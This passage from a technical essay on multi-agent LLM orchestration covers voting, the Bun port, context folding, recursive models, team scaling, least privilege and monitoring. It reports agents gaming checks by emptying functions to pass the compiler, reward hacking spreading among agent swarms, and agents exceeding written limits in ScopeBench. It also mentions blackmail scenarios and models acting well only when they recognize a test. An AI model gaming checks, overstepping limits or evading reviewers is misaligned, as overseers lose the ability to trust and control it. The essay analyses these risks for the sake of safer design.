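A model of voting from *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) helps show how much shared errors reduce reliability. Nine workers vote on each decision. Usually they err independently, but occasionally a shared failure makes all of them much more likely to be wrong. Suppose (with invented numbers) that each worker is wrong 5% of the time normally and 80% of the time during a shared failure, and that shared failures affect 1% of decisions. A single worker then has a 0.3% chance of getting 100 decisions all right. Nine votes raise that to 37%, and more votes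 don't help, because the majority is nearly always wrong during a shared failure. To do better, the engineer has to make shared failures rarer or find a check that isn't subject to them.

Using different models is one way to do this. Pushkin and Abbé found that models mostly stumbled on different moves of the checkers puzzle, so a mixed group of voters might get past steps that defeat each model alone. Mixing models won't help where they make the same errors. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested how 14 fast systems chose actions in an agent loop. In 141 situations, all 14 read every fact correctly but still chose the wrong action. Unrelated errors would have produced no such overlap. GPT-6.1, which deliberates before acting, chose correctly in 88% of all situations but only 40% of those 141. Letting voters talk to each other can make shared errors more common. In *Who Convinced Whom?*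 (2026), all three agents settled on the same wrong answer more often after debate.

### Porting Bun

The rewrite of Bun, a tool that runs and packages JavaScript programs, is a more realistic test because the work was irregular and the pieces affected one another. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this isn't an independent account. But it contains a lot of detail about what went wrong, and Willison confirmed from the installed files that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was running on the new version.

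The agents used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, with up to 64 working at once. The unit of work changed as the project went on:

| Stage | One unit of work | What showed that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | One of 1,448 source files | Two reviewing agents |
| Compiling | The compiler errors in one of about 100 packages | The compiler and two reviewers |
| First runs | A Bun command that crashed | The crash report and two reviewers |
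| Testing | A failing test file | The test suite and two reviewers |

None of Bun's translated code worked after the first stage, and the compiler later listed about 16,000 errors. In MAKER, a single wrong move would have ruined everything after it. Bun's agents could make thousands of mistakes without ruining the rest of the translation, because most files didn't depend on a perfect translation of the previous one, and the compiler and tests would find many of the mistakes later.

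The test suite made this possible. It contained about 60,000 tests with more than a million checks, and the Bun team had written it in TypeScript, so it could test both the Zig and Rust versions. Few projects have such a precise definition of correct behaviour before the work begins.

The reviewers worked in separate contexts and didn't see the author's reasoning. Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong and find out how. They caught several plausible bugs that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Since they were also Claude, they could share the author's blind spots. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured this problem by giving one model different reviewing roles. The errors of an "advocate" and a "domain expert" had correlations between 0.67 and 0.93, where 1 means they always erred together. The errors of a "skeptic" were less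 correlated with the advocate's on some sets of questions, with a low of 0.29, but the correlation reached 0.98 on another. Telling a reviewer to look for faults may therefore help, though how much seems to vary widely.

Within minutes, agents working in the same folder ran commands that set aside or erased one another's unsaved changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies of the code. Later, some tests used so much disk space that the machine crashed several times. Sumner also wanted to divide the code into separate packages, but many parts had circular dependencies that the agents had to resolve before anyone could compile the packages separately.

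Some agents also passed a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to get every package to compile, they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. A compiler accepts an empty function, so passing the check did not show that the work was done. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

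Much of the remaining human work was outside the individual pieces. Sumner decided to translate everything at once and keep the original structure. About three hours of discussion with Claude produced a guide to translating common patterns, and agents then wrote a second document on how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner tried the process on three files before the rest. During the run, Sumner read the agents' output, changed their instructions when the same problem kept appearing, and confirmed that the tests were really running before merging the code.

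The work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Zig always ran an instruction inside a certain kind of check, while Rust removed the whole check from the released version. The tests missed this because the development version still worked.

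Another regression came from a failed handover. An agent wrote 64 as a temporary value where the original had used 2,048, and left a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real number. No later phase did, so large projects hit the resulting limit.

Sumner didn't have a single agent attempt the same port, so it's unclear how much of the success came from splitting the work and how much from a stronger model or an excellent test suite. Still, the port shows that agents can complete a very large task in small pieces without getting every piece right the first time.

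### What makes a good split

A good split specifies exactly what each piece receives and what it must return. Otherwise, the handovers become a new source of errors. Suppose the checked task from earlier, which succeeds 90% of the time over 100 steps, loses something essential in 1% of handovers. Splitting it into 10 pieces adds nine handovers and lowers the success rate to 83%. Splitting it into 100 pieces lowers it to 33%. MAKER avoids this loss because the position of the 20 disks contains everything the next call needs.

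A split also needs checks that take much less effort than the work itself and test the part most likely to go wrong. In the law firm's reconciliation, a program could quickly compare the totals, but it would accept the mistake because the books balance whether the firm records the $23,500 as an asset or as an expense. A more useful check would require the agent to cite, for each bill, the clause that determines how to record it. A program could then confirm that every bill has a citation and that the cited clause exists, but a person or another model would still have to check the hardest part, which is whether a later addendum overrides that clause.

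Finally, the pieces should share as little changeable state as possible. If two agents can edit the same ledger, each may undo the other's work, as happened with Bun's files. Sharing also makes retries harder, because the harness has to remove whatever the failed attempt left behind, which is easy for a draft entry but difficult for a payment. The law firm could have each agent return a list of proposed corrections, then have one program check them for duplicates and post them at the end.

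Some tasks meet these conditions much more easily than others. *Position* (2026), a paper on the use of language models in business, considers invoice reading, pricing rules and validation checks well suited to division into modules, but free-form summaries and ambiguous workflows less so, because a fixed set of rules doesn't capture the reasoning they need. Closing the law firm's books involves both kinds of work. An agent can read each bill separately, but deciding which agreement governs a bill may require documents from several cases. An engineer who divides the work into steps before anyone has read those documents could easily leave a step without the evidence it needs.

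## Narrowing what each model call sees, and dividing work among agents

An agent can decide as it works what each model call needs to see, so an engineer doesn't have to divide the task in advance. It can search for documents, keep notes, or give part of the task to a sub-agent and read only its answer. These choices are part of the harness, and Chen and colleagues find that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can complete more than the model does. In published tests, narrowing the context and dividing the work help most when the input is too big for the context window or the parts of the task are independent. They help little, and sometimes do harm, when each decision depends on the one before.

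### What each method keeps and loses

| Method | What the model sees | What stays outside the context | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval on demand | The request and the passages a search returned | All other documents | Evidence that no search matched |
| Written notes | The notes and the most recent steps | Older steps | Details the model didn't write down |
| Fresh start from a task record | Completed steps and their results | The earlier conversation | The reasons behind decisions |
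| Context-Folding | The main thread and a short report on each finished subtask | The steps within each subtask | Whatever the report omits |
| Recursive Language Model | The input's length and short extracts | The input itself | Text that no model call reads |
| Codex's notes with search | Notes, recent steps and search results | Earlier context windows, word for word | Details that the model neither noted nor searched for |

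A system can retrieve text once, before the model starts, by fetching the passages that most resemble the request. An agent can also search repeatedly and change its query after reading the results, as the system in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* does. Repeated searching gives the agent more chances to find a document, but it will still miss a document that none of its queries match. In the law firm's case, a search for "costs recorded in the wrong place" could easily miss the addendum.

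Written notes preserve information already identified as important. Anthropic's research agent saves its plan to a separate memory at the start because the harness cuts off context beyond 200,000 tokens. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a more elaborate version in Codex that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for a requirement or test result missing from the notes.

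In principle, this keeps losses from compounding over repeated compactions. If the model writes 90% of the rules into notes that nobody rewrites, 90% are still there ten windows later, and a search may recover some of the rest. But OpenAI doesn't report how much this helps. Search also works only if the model runs it, and when a prohibition is missing from an agent's context, there is little to prompt the agent to search for it.

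A fresh start goes further and replaces the whole conversation with a record of the task. In *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, Prakash describes software that saves the result of every step that touches the outside world. After a crash, the program restarts from the beginning, skips the completed steps and rebuilds its state from the record. An agent that had already ordered spare parts wouldn't order them again, unless the crash came after the order but before the software recorded it.

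Office work rarely has a record as complete as the position of the disks in MAKER's puzzle. For example, the record may not show why one agent rejected a cheaper supplier, so a new agent could reconsider and choose differently.

### Folding away a finished subtask

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent two extra tools. The first, *branch*, opens a subtask with its own instructions, which the agent works on with the main thread still in its context. The second, *return*, ends the subtask with a short message. The harness then deletes the steps in between and keeps only the message. In one example, four branches reduced a history of 107,000 tokens to 6,000.

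Compaction shortens the context whenever it fills up, even mid-subtask, whereas folding does so at the end of a subtask, when the agent should be able to identify what matters. The agent still has to predict what later subtasks will need.

Sun and colleagues tested a model with 36 billion parameters on 150 web research questions and 500 software repairs. The folding agent had a context of about 32,000 tokens and could open ten branches. Its main competitor kept up to 327,000 tokens in context.

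| Agent | Training for the task | Web research | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | None | 47.8% | 55.2% |
| Folds | None | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Keeps everything | Standard | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summarizes when full | Standard | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folds | Standard | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folds | Standard, plus penalties for poor folding | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Without training, folding did worse than keeping everything in context. When both methods had the same training, folding beat keeping everything by 2.7 points on web research but trailed it by 1 point on software repairs. Most of the best agent's 8-point lead on web research therefore came from the extra penalties, which applied when the main thread grew too long, a branch strayed from its subtask or a tool call failed. On software repairs, the best agent led by 0.6 points, or three tasks out of 500.

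The best folding agent also made almost twice as many tool calls on web research as the agent that kept everything in context, so some of its lead may come from looking at more pages. Its small context may have allowed this, since it could keep searching without filling the window. The advantage grew when Sun and colleagues combined up to 50 separate questions into one request, a task that divides naturally.

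### Letting a program read the input

A Recursive Language Model keeps even the user's input out of the context. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe the procedure:

1. The harness stores the input as a variable in a Python environment. It tells the model how long the input is, shows a short extract from the beginning and explains how to read the rest.
2. The model writes code to search the input or print parts of it. The harness shortens anything the code prints before the model sees it.
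3. The code can also send pieces of the input to other model calls, for example in a loop over every line, and store their answers in new variables.
4. The loop ends when the code sets a variable that holds the final answer.

With this design, two lines of code can start thousands of calls, whereas an ordinary agent is limited to a handful because it has to write out each request to a sub-agent. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a related design in which the model works on each subproblem in a new context, sees only that context, and returns only the answer to the parent context.

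Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5, using the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls inside the code. The tasks were questions about a body of code, web research over 1,000 documents, questions that require classifying nearly every line of a text, and questions about pairs of lines:

| Method | Code (up to 4.2M tokens) | Web research (6–11M) | Every line (131K) | Pairs of lines (32K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
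| GPT-5 with the input in its context | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| The same, with code and keyword retrieval | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, but with no model calls inside the code | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, three levels of calls | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

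GPT-5 scored zero on web research because the documents didn't fit in its 272,000-token window. Every method that kept the documents outside the context did far better, and an ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file scored highest. Letting the code call models raised the score only slightly, from 88.0 to about 92. On questions about pairs of lines, GPT-5 failed even though the input filled only an eighth of its window, and each additional level of calls raised the score. That set has only 20 questions, so the exact figures aren't very reliable, but a rise from 0.1 to 76.0 is too large to be chance.

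The comparison is somewhat unfair to compaction because Zhang and colleagues, to save money, had the much weaker GPT-5-nano write the summaries. Recursion can also cost more than a single model call. Questions about every line cost an average of $0.43 with one level of recursive calls, compared with $0.14 for GPT-5 alone. A few runs that struggled to find an answer cost far more than the rest.

Recursion can hurt performance when the model divides a problem badly. On a set of long reasoning problems, recursion raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6% and its computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to divide the problems, mathematics rose to 32.0%, computer science to 46.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. Evidently the model could solve well-chosen subproblems but didn't reliably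 choose them itself.

### How much longer windows have changed this

Better long-context models have probably reduced these gains, but these experiments don't measure by how much, because none of them includes a model like Astra. Some inputs that were too long for GPT-5 would fit in Astra's window, and Astra's high scores on MRCR weaken the case for retrieval when the whole input fits. In the folding experiment, GPT-5 with its full history scored 79.3% on web research and 71.8% on software repairs, so using a stronger model made more difference than adding folding to the weaker one.

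Two kinds of gain should last longer. The first is on inputs too large for any window listed so far, such as six million tokens of documents. OpenAI built notes and search for Astra even though that model had near-perfect scores, which suggests that real coding sessions still outgrow a window of a million tokens. The second is on tasks such as the one about pairs of lines, where models failed at a length they handled easily in 2025. A bigger window wouldn't have prevented that failure, though better reasoning might have.

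Narrowing has its own cost, as in Mittal's experiment, where models did worse with a shortened history, probably because it removed their own working.

### Two companies on splitting the work

A folding agent works on one subtask at a time. An agent with several sub-agents can run them in parallel, but none of them can see what the others are doing. In June 2025, two companies published seemingly opposite advice about this within a day of each other.

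Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent plans the search and usually starts three to five sub-agents. The sub-agents search independently and report back to the lead agent, which decides whether to start more. On Anthropic's internal test, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. Sub-agents could split up the companies, while the single agent searched them one by one and failed.

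This is a relative gain on a private test, and Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores. By Anthropic's figures, a multi-agent system also uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about 4 times). Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on a web research benchmark, and it attributes multi-agent systems' success mainly to using enough tokens. A single agent with the same number of tokens, perhaps with folding, might have closed much of the gap.

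*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), by an employee of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against teams of agents. Yan starts with the example of a request to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One sub-agent is assigned the background and another the bird. The first misunderstands and builds scenery in the style of Super Mario, the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a final agent has to combine them.

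Giving both sub-agents the full request would fix the misunderstanding, but the bird and background could still have different styles. Yan attributed this to the implicit decisions in every action. An agent that draws a green pipe has also chosen a color scheme, which the other agent hasn't been told about. Yan therefore recommended a single agent that sees its whole history, with a separate model to compress that history for very long tasks.

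The two positions were closer than they seemed. Sub-agents that search the web rarely make choices that the other agents must follow, whereas programmers make such choices in almost every line of code. Anthropic itself advised against using teams of agents for work in which they need the same context or depend heavily on one another, which it said includes most coding tasks.

Both companies have since changed their positions. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (January 2026) advised that single agents handle most business workflows well. Coleman's *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, a team of agents uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's coding tool has gained more ways to divide work. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) suggests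 sub-agents for side tasks that would otherwise fill the main context with files, such as finding out how an existing service handles logins. Anthropic's documentation for the tool also describes teams of agents that one session starts and supervises.

Cognition came to accept teams of agents in which only one writes and the others contribute information or criticism. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that this arrangement works. The best example is a reviewer that receives Devin's code but not the history behind it. It finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer worked best when it shared no context with Devin beforehand, which Yan attributes partly to its shorter context and partly to its freedom to question the user's instructions. Yan doesn't report how many of the reported bugs were false alarms, or how many bugs Devin would find by checking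 its own code again.

Cognition also runs manager agents that divide larger projects among other copies of Devin. These managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and to write as if the other agents had the same context they did. An agent that found something relevant to another agent's work didn't pass it on by default.

In the port of Bun, up to 64 agents wrote code at once, but this conflicts with Yan's condition less than it seems to. Sumner had already made most of the decisions that the agents would otherwise have made separately, and the test suite exposed many of the remaining conflicts. Yan similarly says that other large demonstrations, such as agents building a C compiler, had a simple test of success that most software projects lack.

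### The same tokens, organized five ways

To see whether division itself helps, a researcher has to give the single agent and the team the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this at Google with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every system the same tools, instructions and total budget for reasoning, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

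- In an *independent* team, agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a *centralized* team, a lead agent assigns the work, checks the results and combines them.
- In a *decentralized* team, agents discuss the problem with one another until they agree.
- A *hybrid* team has a lead agent and also lets the others exchange messages.

They tested these on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. Three of the benchmarks show the range of results:

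| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% | 60.4% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 51.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% | 34.6% |

The centralized team improved performance on financial analysis by 80.8%, while the teams performed 39% to 70% worse on Minecraft. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%.

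Runs of the two extreme tasks show why. To assess a merger, one agent can study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall, in three turns. A team of agents assigned the recipe to one member, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third did anything necessary. The agents' messages to each other used tokens that the single agent could spend on the task. Kim and colleagues rated the two benchmarks almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so complexity alone doesn't explain the difference.

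They also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This fits the table, but the Minecraft task was both the most sequential and the one that single agents did best, so it's hard to tell which of the two explains why teams didn't help there. Teams didn't always help below 45% either. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, single agents scored 34.4% and centralized teams scored 27.8%. If the threshold holds, teams should become less useful on any given task as models improve, but they should also become able to handle harder tasks.

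Kim and colleagues held the budget fixed at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so every message between agents left fewer tokens for the task itself. With so little reasoning, the contexts were probably short, so the teams had little chance to benefit from what may be their main advantage on long tasks, which is that each agent has less to read. Anthropic let its team use more tokens. Its test shows what a company can gain if it is willing to pay for them, but not whether the gain came from dividing the work or from the extra tokens.

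In the study's best-known result, Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the record of each run, and not how often teams fail. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed 53.4% of the time. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues used to predict success, error amplification by itself had no significant effect.

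Adding agents also increases the work of coordination faster than it adds workers. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns a team of $n$ agents takes:

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

By this curve, going from three agents to six raises the number of turns from about 24 to 69. The curve is only a rough guide because it fits averages over very different kinds of team.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build applications, found that the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that. The total kept rising with every agent added, and tokens per agent don't measure the quality of the application, so eight isn't necessarily the best team size.

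### A handoff that loses the fact, and one that carries it

Cemri and colleagues published the best-known classification of team failures in 2025. As Albayaydh and colleagues summarize it, the classification has 14 types of failure in three groups, and examples of each have already come up:

- *Specification issues* arise when an agent gets an unclear or incomplete task. Anthropic's lead agent once told its sub-agents just to research the semiconductor shortage. One studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others did the same work on current supply chains.
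- *Inter-agent misalignment* occurs when agents act on conflicting or missing information from one another, like the makers of the bird and the background.
- *Verification failures* occur when nobody properly checks the result, as when Bun's agents got code to compile by leaving functions empty.

A better model might avoid some of these errors, but a handoff can fail even if both agents do their part well. Suppose the law firm's lead agent has one sub-agent read the client's agreements and another classify the bills. (The details here are invented.) The first sub-agent reads the main agreement and reports:

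> Court fees and travel are client cost advances. All other costs are expenses of the firm. No problems found.

This is an accurate summary of the main agreement. But the sub-agent never opened the addendum, which makes outside lawyers' fees an advance, so the summary doesn't mention it. The second sub-agent receives the $23,500 in bills, applies the rule correctly and leaves them among the expenses. The lead agent sees two reports that agree, and it can't tell whether "no problems found" means that the sub-agent read everything or stopped after one document.

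The engineer could instead require a record with fixed fields, and have a program check it before the second sub-agent starts:

| Field | Entry | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Outside lawyers' fees are client cost advances | Nothing, because this takes judgment |
| Source | Addendum, clause 3, with the exact wording | The clause exists and contains those words |
| Clause it replaces | Main agreement, clause 8 | The clause exists and the addendum is newer |
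| Bills affected | Two bills, $23,500 in total | The bills are in the ledger and add up |
| Documents in the case folder | Six | The number matches the folder |
| Documents not opened | None | The log shows that the sub-agent opened all six |

If the sub-agent had skipped the addendum, the last check would have failed, and the harness could have sent the work back. The program can run this check without interpreting the addendum or judging its importance. Anthropic's own fix was similar. The lead agent gave each sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and tools, and clear boundaries.

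Even a partial check would help a lot in a task with many handoffs. In the earlier example, losing something essential in 1% of handoffs lowered the success rate from about 90% to 83% with nine handoffs and to 33% with 99. If the program catches nine out of ten omissions and the sub-agent then supplies what was missing, the loss per handoff falls to 0.1%, and the success rate rises to about 90% with nine handoffs and 82% with 99.

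The check still can't detect an agent that opened the addendum but misread it, and it assumes that the right documents are in the folder. In Kim and colleagues' study, a lead agent served a similar but broader purpose. Agents in centralized teams overlooked something already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. More communication also caused problems. In hybrid teams, 12.4% of cases involved misread messages, conflicting assignments or similar failures.

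### When agents can see one another's work

Dividing work among agents lets one agent check another. As with voting, this makes errors easier to catch only to the extent that the agents fail independently, which may not be the case if they can see one another's work.

In November 2026, Sumer Vaid published *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, such as making code compile by emptying its functions. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating continued on new tasks.

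This could weaken a safeguard in which two agents do the same job and a program compares their results. Suppose, as an invented example, that each agent cheats 2% of the time on its own. If they act independently, both cheat in 1 case out of 2,500. If the second agent sees the first one's work and cheats half the time when the first has cheated, both cheat in 1 case out of 100, or 25 times as often. When both use the same trick, their results may match, and the comparison would then miss the cheating.

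Rejecting a cheat might not end the cheating if the team shares a record of its discussions, because a reviewer who describes the cheat there also shows it to everyone else. Bun's reviewers worked in separate contexts, which may have helped their rejections stop it.

Yan's original advice to share full histories between agents carries the same risk. A shared history prevents the mismatch between the bird and the background, but it also passes on any cheating it contains, much as some models in Menon and colleagues' simulations continued the drift of the agent they replaced. A fixed record of results and sources carries much less of this risk because it leaves out how the previous agent behaved. The receiving agent then needs another way to learn of decisions that affect its own work, such as a required field where the sender lists them.

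## Whether narrow tasks make autonomous agents safer

A narrow task makes an agent safer mainly when it comes with narrow permissions. An agent processing a single invoice can still do great damage if it has the password to the firm's bank account. The safety case for narrow tasks usually combines three claims: agents fail less often on them, their failures do less damage, and they have less opportunity to pursue aims of their own. The claim about damage has the best support, provided that software enforces the limits. In several tests from 2026, agents often exceeded limits set only by written instructions.

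### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose the law firm divides its December reconciliation so that each sub-agent reads one client's folder and returns a list of proposed corrections.

The sub-agents may fail less often, because each has less to read and a program can check each list. But teams of agents often did worse than single agents on tasks where each decision depended on the last. Fewer failures don't always mean fewer harmful ones. A program that rejects lists with missing fields would prevent many failures, but it would still accept a complete, well-formatted entry for the wrong account. If the lists become more accurate, the partners may stop reading them, and the remaining errors could do more harm.

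Even if the sub-agents are no more accurate than the single agent was, their failures should do less damage, because no sub-agent can post an entry or make a payment. The harness sets these limits, and an engineer can check them without knowing how the model works.

Finally, the sub-agents have *less room to pursue aims of their own*. Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" to mean a model following its own motivation against the user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. In earlier tests, frontier models took harmful actions in invented scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage, though Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail scenarios. A sub-agent that reads one folder for a few minutes and keeps no memory has little chance to carry out such a plan. This claim is the hardest to test because a model with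 a harmful aim might behave well whenever it recognizes a test.

### How limited access changes the odds of harm

Let $n$ be the number of actions in a run that can reach live systems, $h$ the chance that an action is a harmful error, and $c$ the share of those errors that a review catches in time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one harmful error getting through is

$$P = 1 - \big(1 - h(1-c)\big)^{n}$$

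Suppose a firm's agent takes 400 actions in a run, each with a 0.1% chance of a harmful error (these figures are invented). The firm could let every action reach its live systems, or it could have the agent do most of its work on copies and drafts, so that only 20 actions reach the live systems.

| Arrangement | Actions that reach live systems | Errors caught by review | Chance of at least one harmful error |
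|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 400 | 0% | 33% |
| Review only | 400 | 90% | 3.9% |
| Limited access only | 20 | 0% | 2.0% |
| Both | 20 | 90% | 0.2% |

The agent has the same error rate in all four rows. Limiting its access lowers the risk by a factor of about 17, and review lowers it by a further factor of 10. But a firm that ran 1,000 such tasks would still have an 86% chance of at least one harmful error under the safest arrangement, so how much harm each error can do also matters. If the harness refuses any entry above $1,000, the 20 live actions can misplace at most $20,000, whatever the agent's error rate.

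The 0.2% estimate is probably too low. The 20 live actions include the posting itself, so they may well be riskier than the rest. If half of the expected harmful errors fall within those 20 actions, the chance of harm is about 2%. Errors in the other 380 actions can also cause harm, because a wrong draft may become a wrong entry. If one in ten of those errors carries over, that alone would raise the chance of harm from 0.2% to about 0.6%.

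The two protections differ most if the errors are deliberate. An agent pursuing a harmful aim could choose the actions a reviewer is least likely to question, so a 90% catch rate for honest mistakes would be a poor guide to how many of those actions the reviewer would catch. The reduction from 400 actions to 20 doesn't depend on the agent's motives, as long as the barrier holds.

### Giving an agent only the access it needs

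Security engineers call this kind of restriction least privilege, meaning that each person or program gets only the permissions its work requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Companies settled for giving people permissions by job because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. The paper argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the work.

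Most systems are far from this ideal. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of cloud accounts that used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more access than they needed. An agent given such an account also gets its unused permissions.

Removing tools from a list is only part of the job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a system can limit an agent. The examples from the law firm are invented:

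| What the system limits | Example |
|---|---|
| The tools the agent can see | Ledger search and draft entries, but no payments |
| When it may use a tool | Draft entries only once it has opened every document in the folder |
| What it may enter | This client's case only, with a maximum amount |
| What data comes back | Bills with the bank details removed |
| What a sub-agent may do | Read one folder, even if the lead agent can read them all |

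Least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task requires, does more for safety when the task is narrow. An agent asked to "close the December books" could need nearly every record the firm has, so least privilege would restrict it very little, while one asked to "check the bills in this case" needs only one folder. Dividing a task makes tight access limits possible but doesn't impose them.

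Tight limits can also block work the firm wants done. A sub-agent limited to one folder would miss the addendum again if it were filed in another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a task's boundaries can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may ask for more access than the user intended. The paper recommends judging these systems by wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria for this.

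An easier alternative is to label each tool by how powerful it is and let the agent choose the weakest one that will do. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested this. On the larger models, the labels cut premature choices of overpowered tools by half to two thirds. But in most models, the agent still turned to the powerful tool after trying the standard ones. The labels mainly delayed the choice, and the paper concludes that the system still has to enforce limits on tool use.

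### Approvals and actions that someone can undo

Some tasks require a dangerous action, such as a payment, so the system can't forbid it. It can instead pause until a person approves the action. The law firm's partner, for example, might approve every entry before it reaches the ledger.

This works only if the partner reads the requests. If 0.1% of actions contain harmful errors, almost all requests are harmless, and people who see many harmless requests in a row tend to start approving them without looking, which is called approval fatigue. Suppose the partner catches 90% of harmful errors at 20 requests per run, but only 30% at 400. The chance of harm per run is then 0.2% with 20 requests and 24% with 400, so asking about everything would be barely safer than having no limits.

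Approval fatigue can also undo least privilege. If an agent starts with few permissions and must ask for each new one, the user has to keep interrupting other work to answer. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* predicts that users in this position will likely approve broad increases in access just to make progress. One such approval could raise the number of live actions from 20 back to 400. The paper does not measure this behavior, but the prediction fits how people treat permission requests on their phones.

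OpenAI tested an automatic reviewer, Auto-review, on computer tasks it had selected to provoke misbehaviour. With the reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate fell from 22.0% to 4.3%, a reduction of about 80%. GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 2.4% to 1.8%, a reduction of 25%. The difference for Astra is small enough that chance may have played a part, but a better model's remaining failures may also be harder to recognize. If so, the share of failures caught on one model wouldn't apply to its successor. OpenAI also says its safety checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

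Making actions reversible reduces the harm from errors that get past every reviewer. An accountant can correct a wrong entry with an opposite one, but money sent to the wrong supplier may be gone. Engineers can often add a delay before an action becomes final, for example by holding payments until the next morning or keeping deleted emails in a folder for 30 days. If Summer Yue's agent could only have moved emails to such a folder, the lost instruction would have mattered much less. A delay helps only if someone notices the error before the delay ends. Some errors can't be reversed, such as showing a confidential document to the wrong person.

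### Whether agents stay within stated limits

Enforcing limits takes work that would be unnecessary if agents respected them anyway. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), who work at the security company Dreadnode, tested whether they do in *ScopeBench*, using eight models and 30 security-testing tasks. In every task, the agent can reach its goal only by doing something its instructions forbid, so an agent that respects the limit has to stop without finishing. In one task, the agent may read support tickets but must not change who is responsible for them.

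Each model attempted every task three times without limits, to measure its ability, and six times with them. If an agent submitted the correct answer despite a limit, it must have broken that limit. An AI judge checked the records of the other runs for violations. The judge was somewhat too strict. A human expert agreed with it on only 36 of 50 runs it had flagged, but found no violations in 50 runs it had passed. The last column corrects for this.

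| Model | Finished without limits | Stayed within limits | Stayed within limits, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 70.0% | 77.4% |
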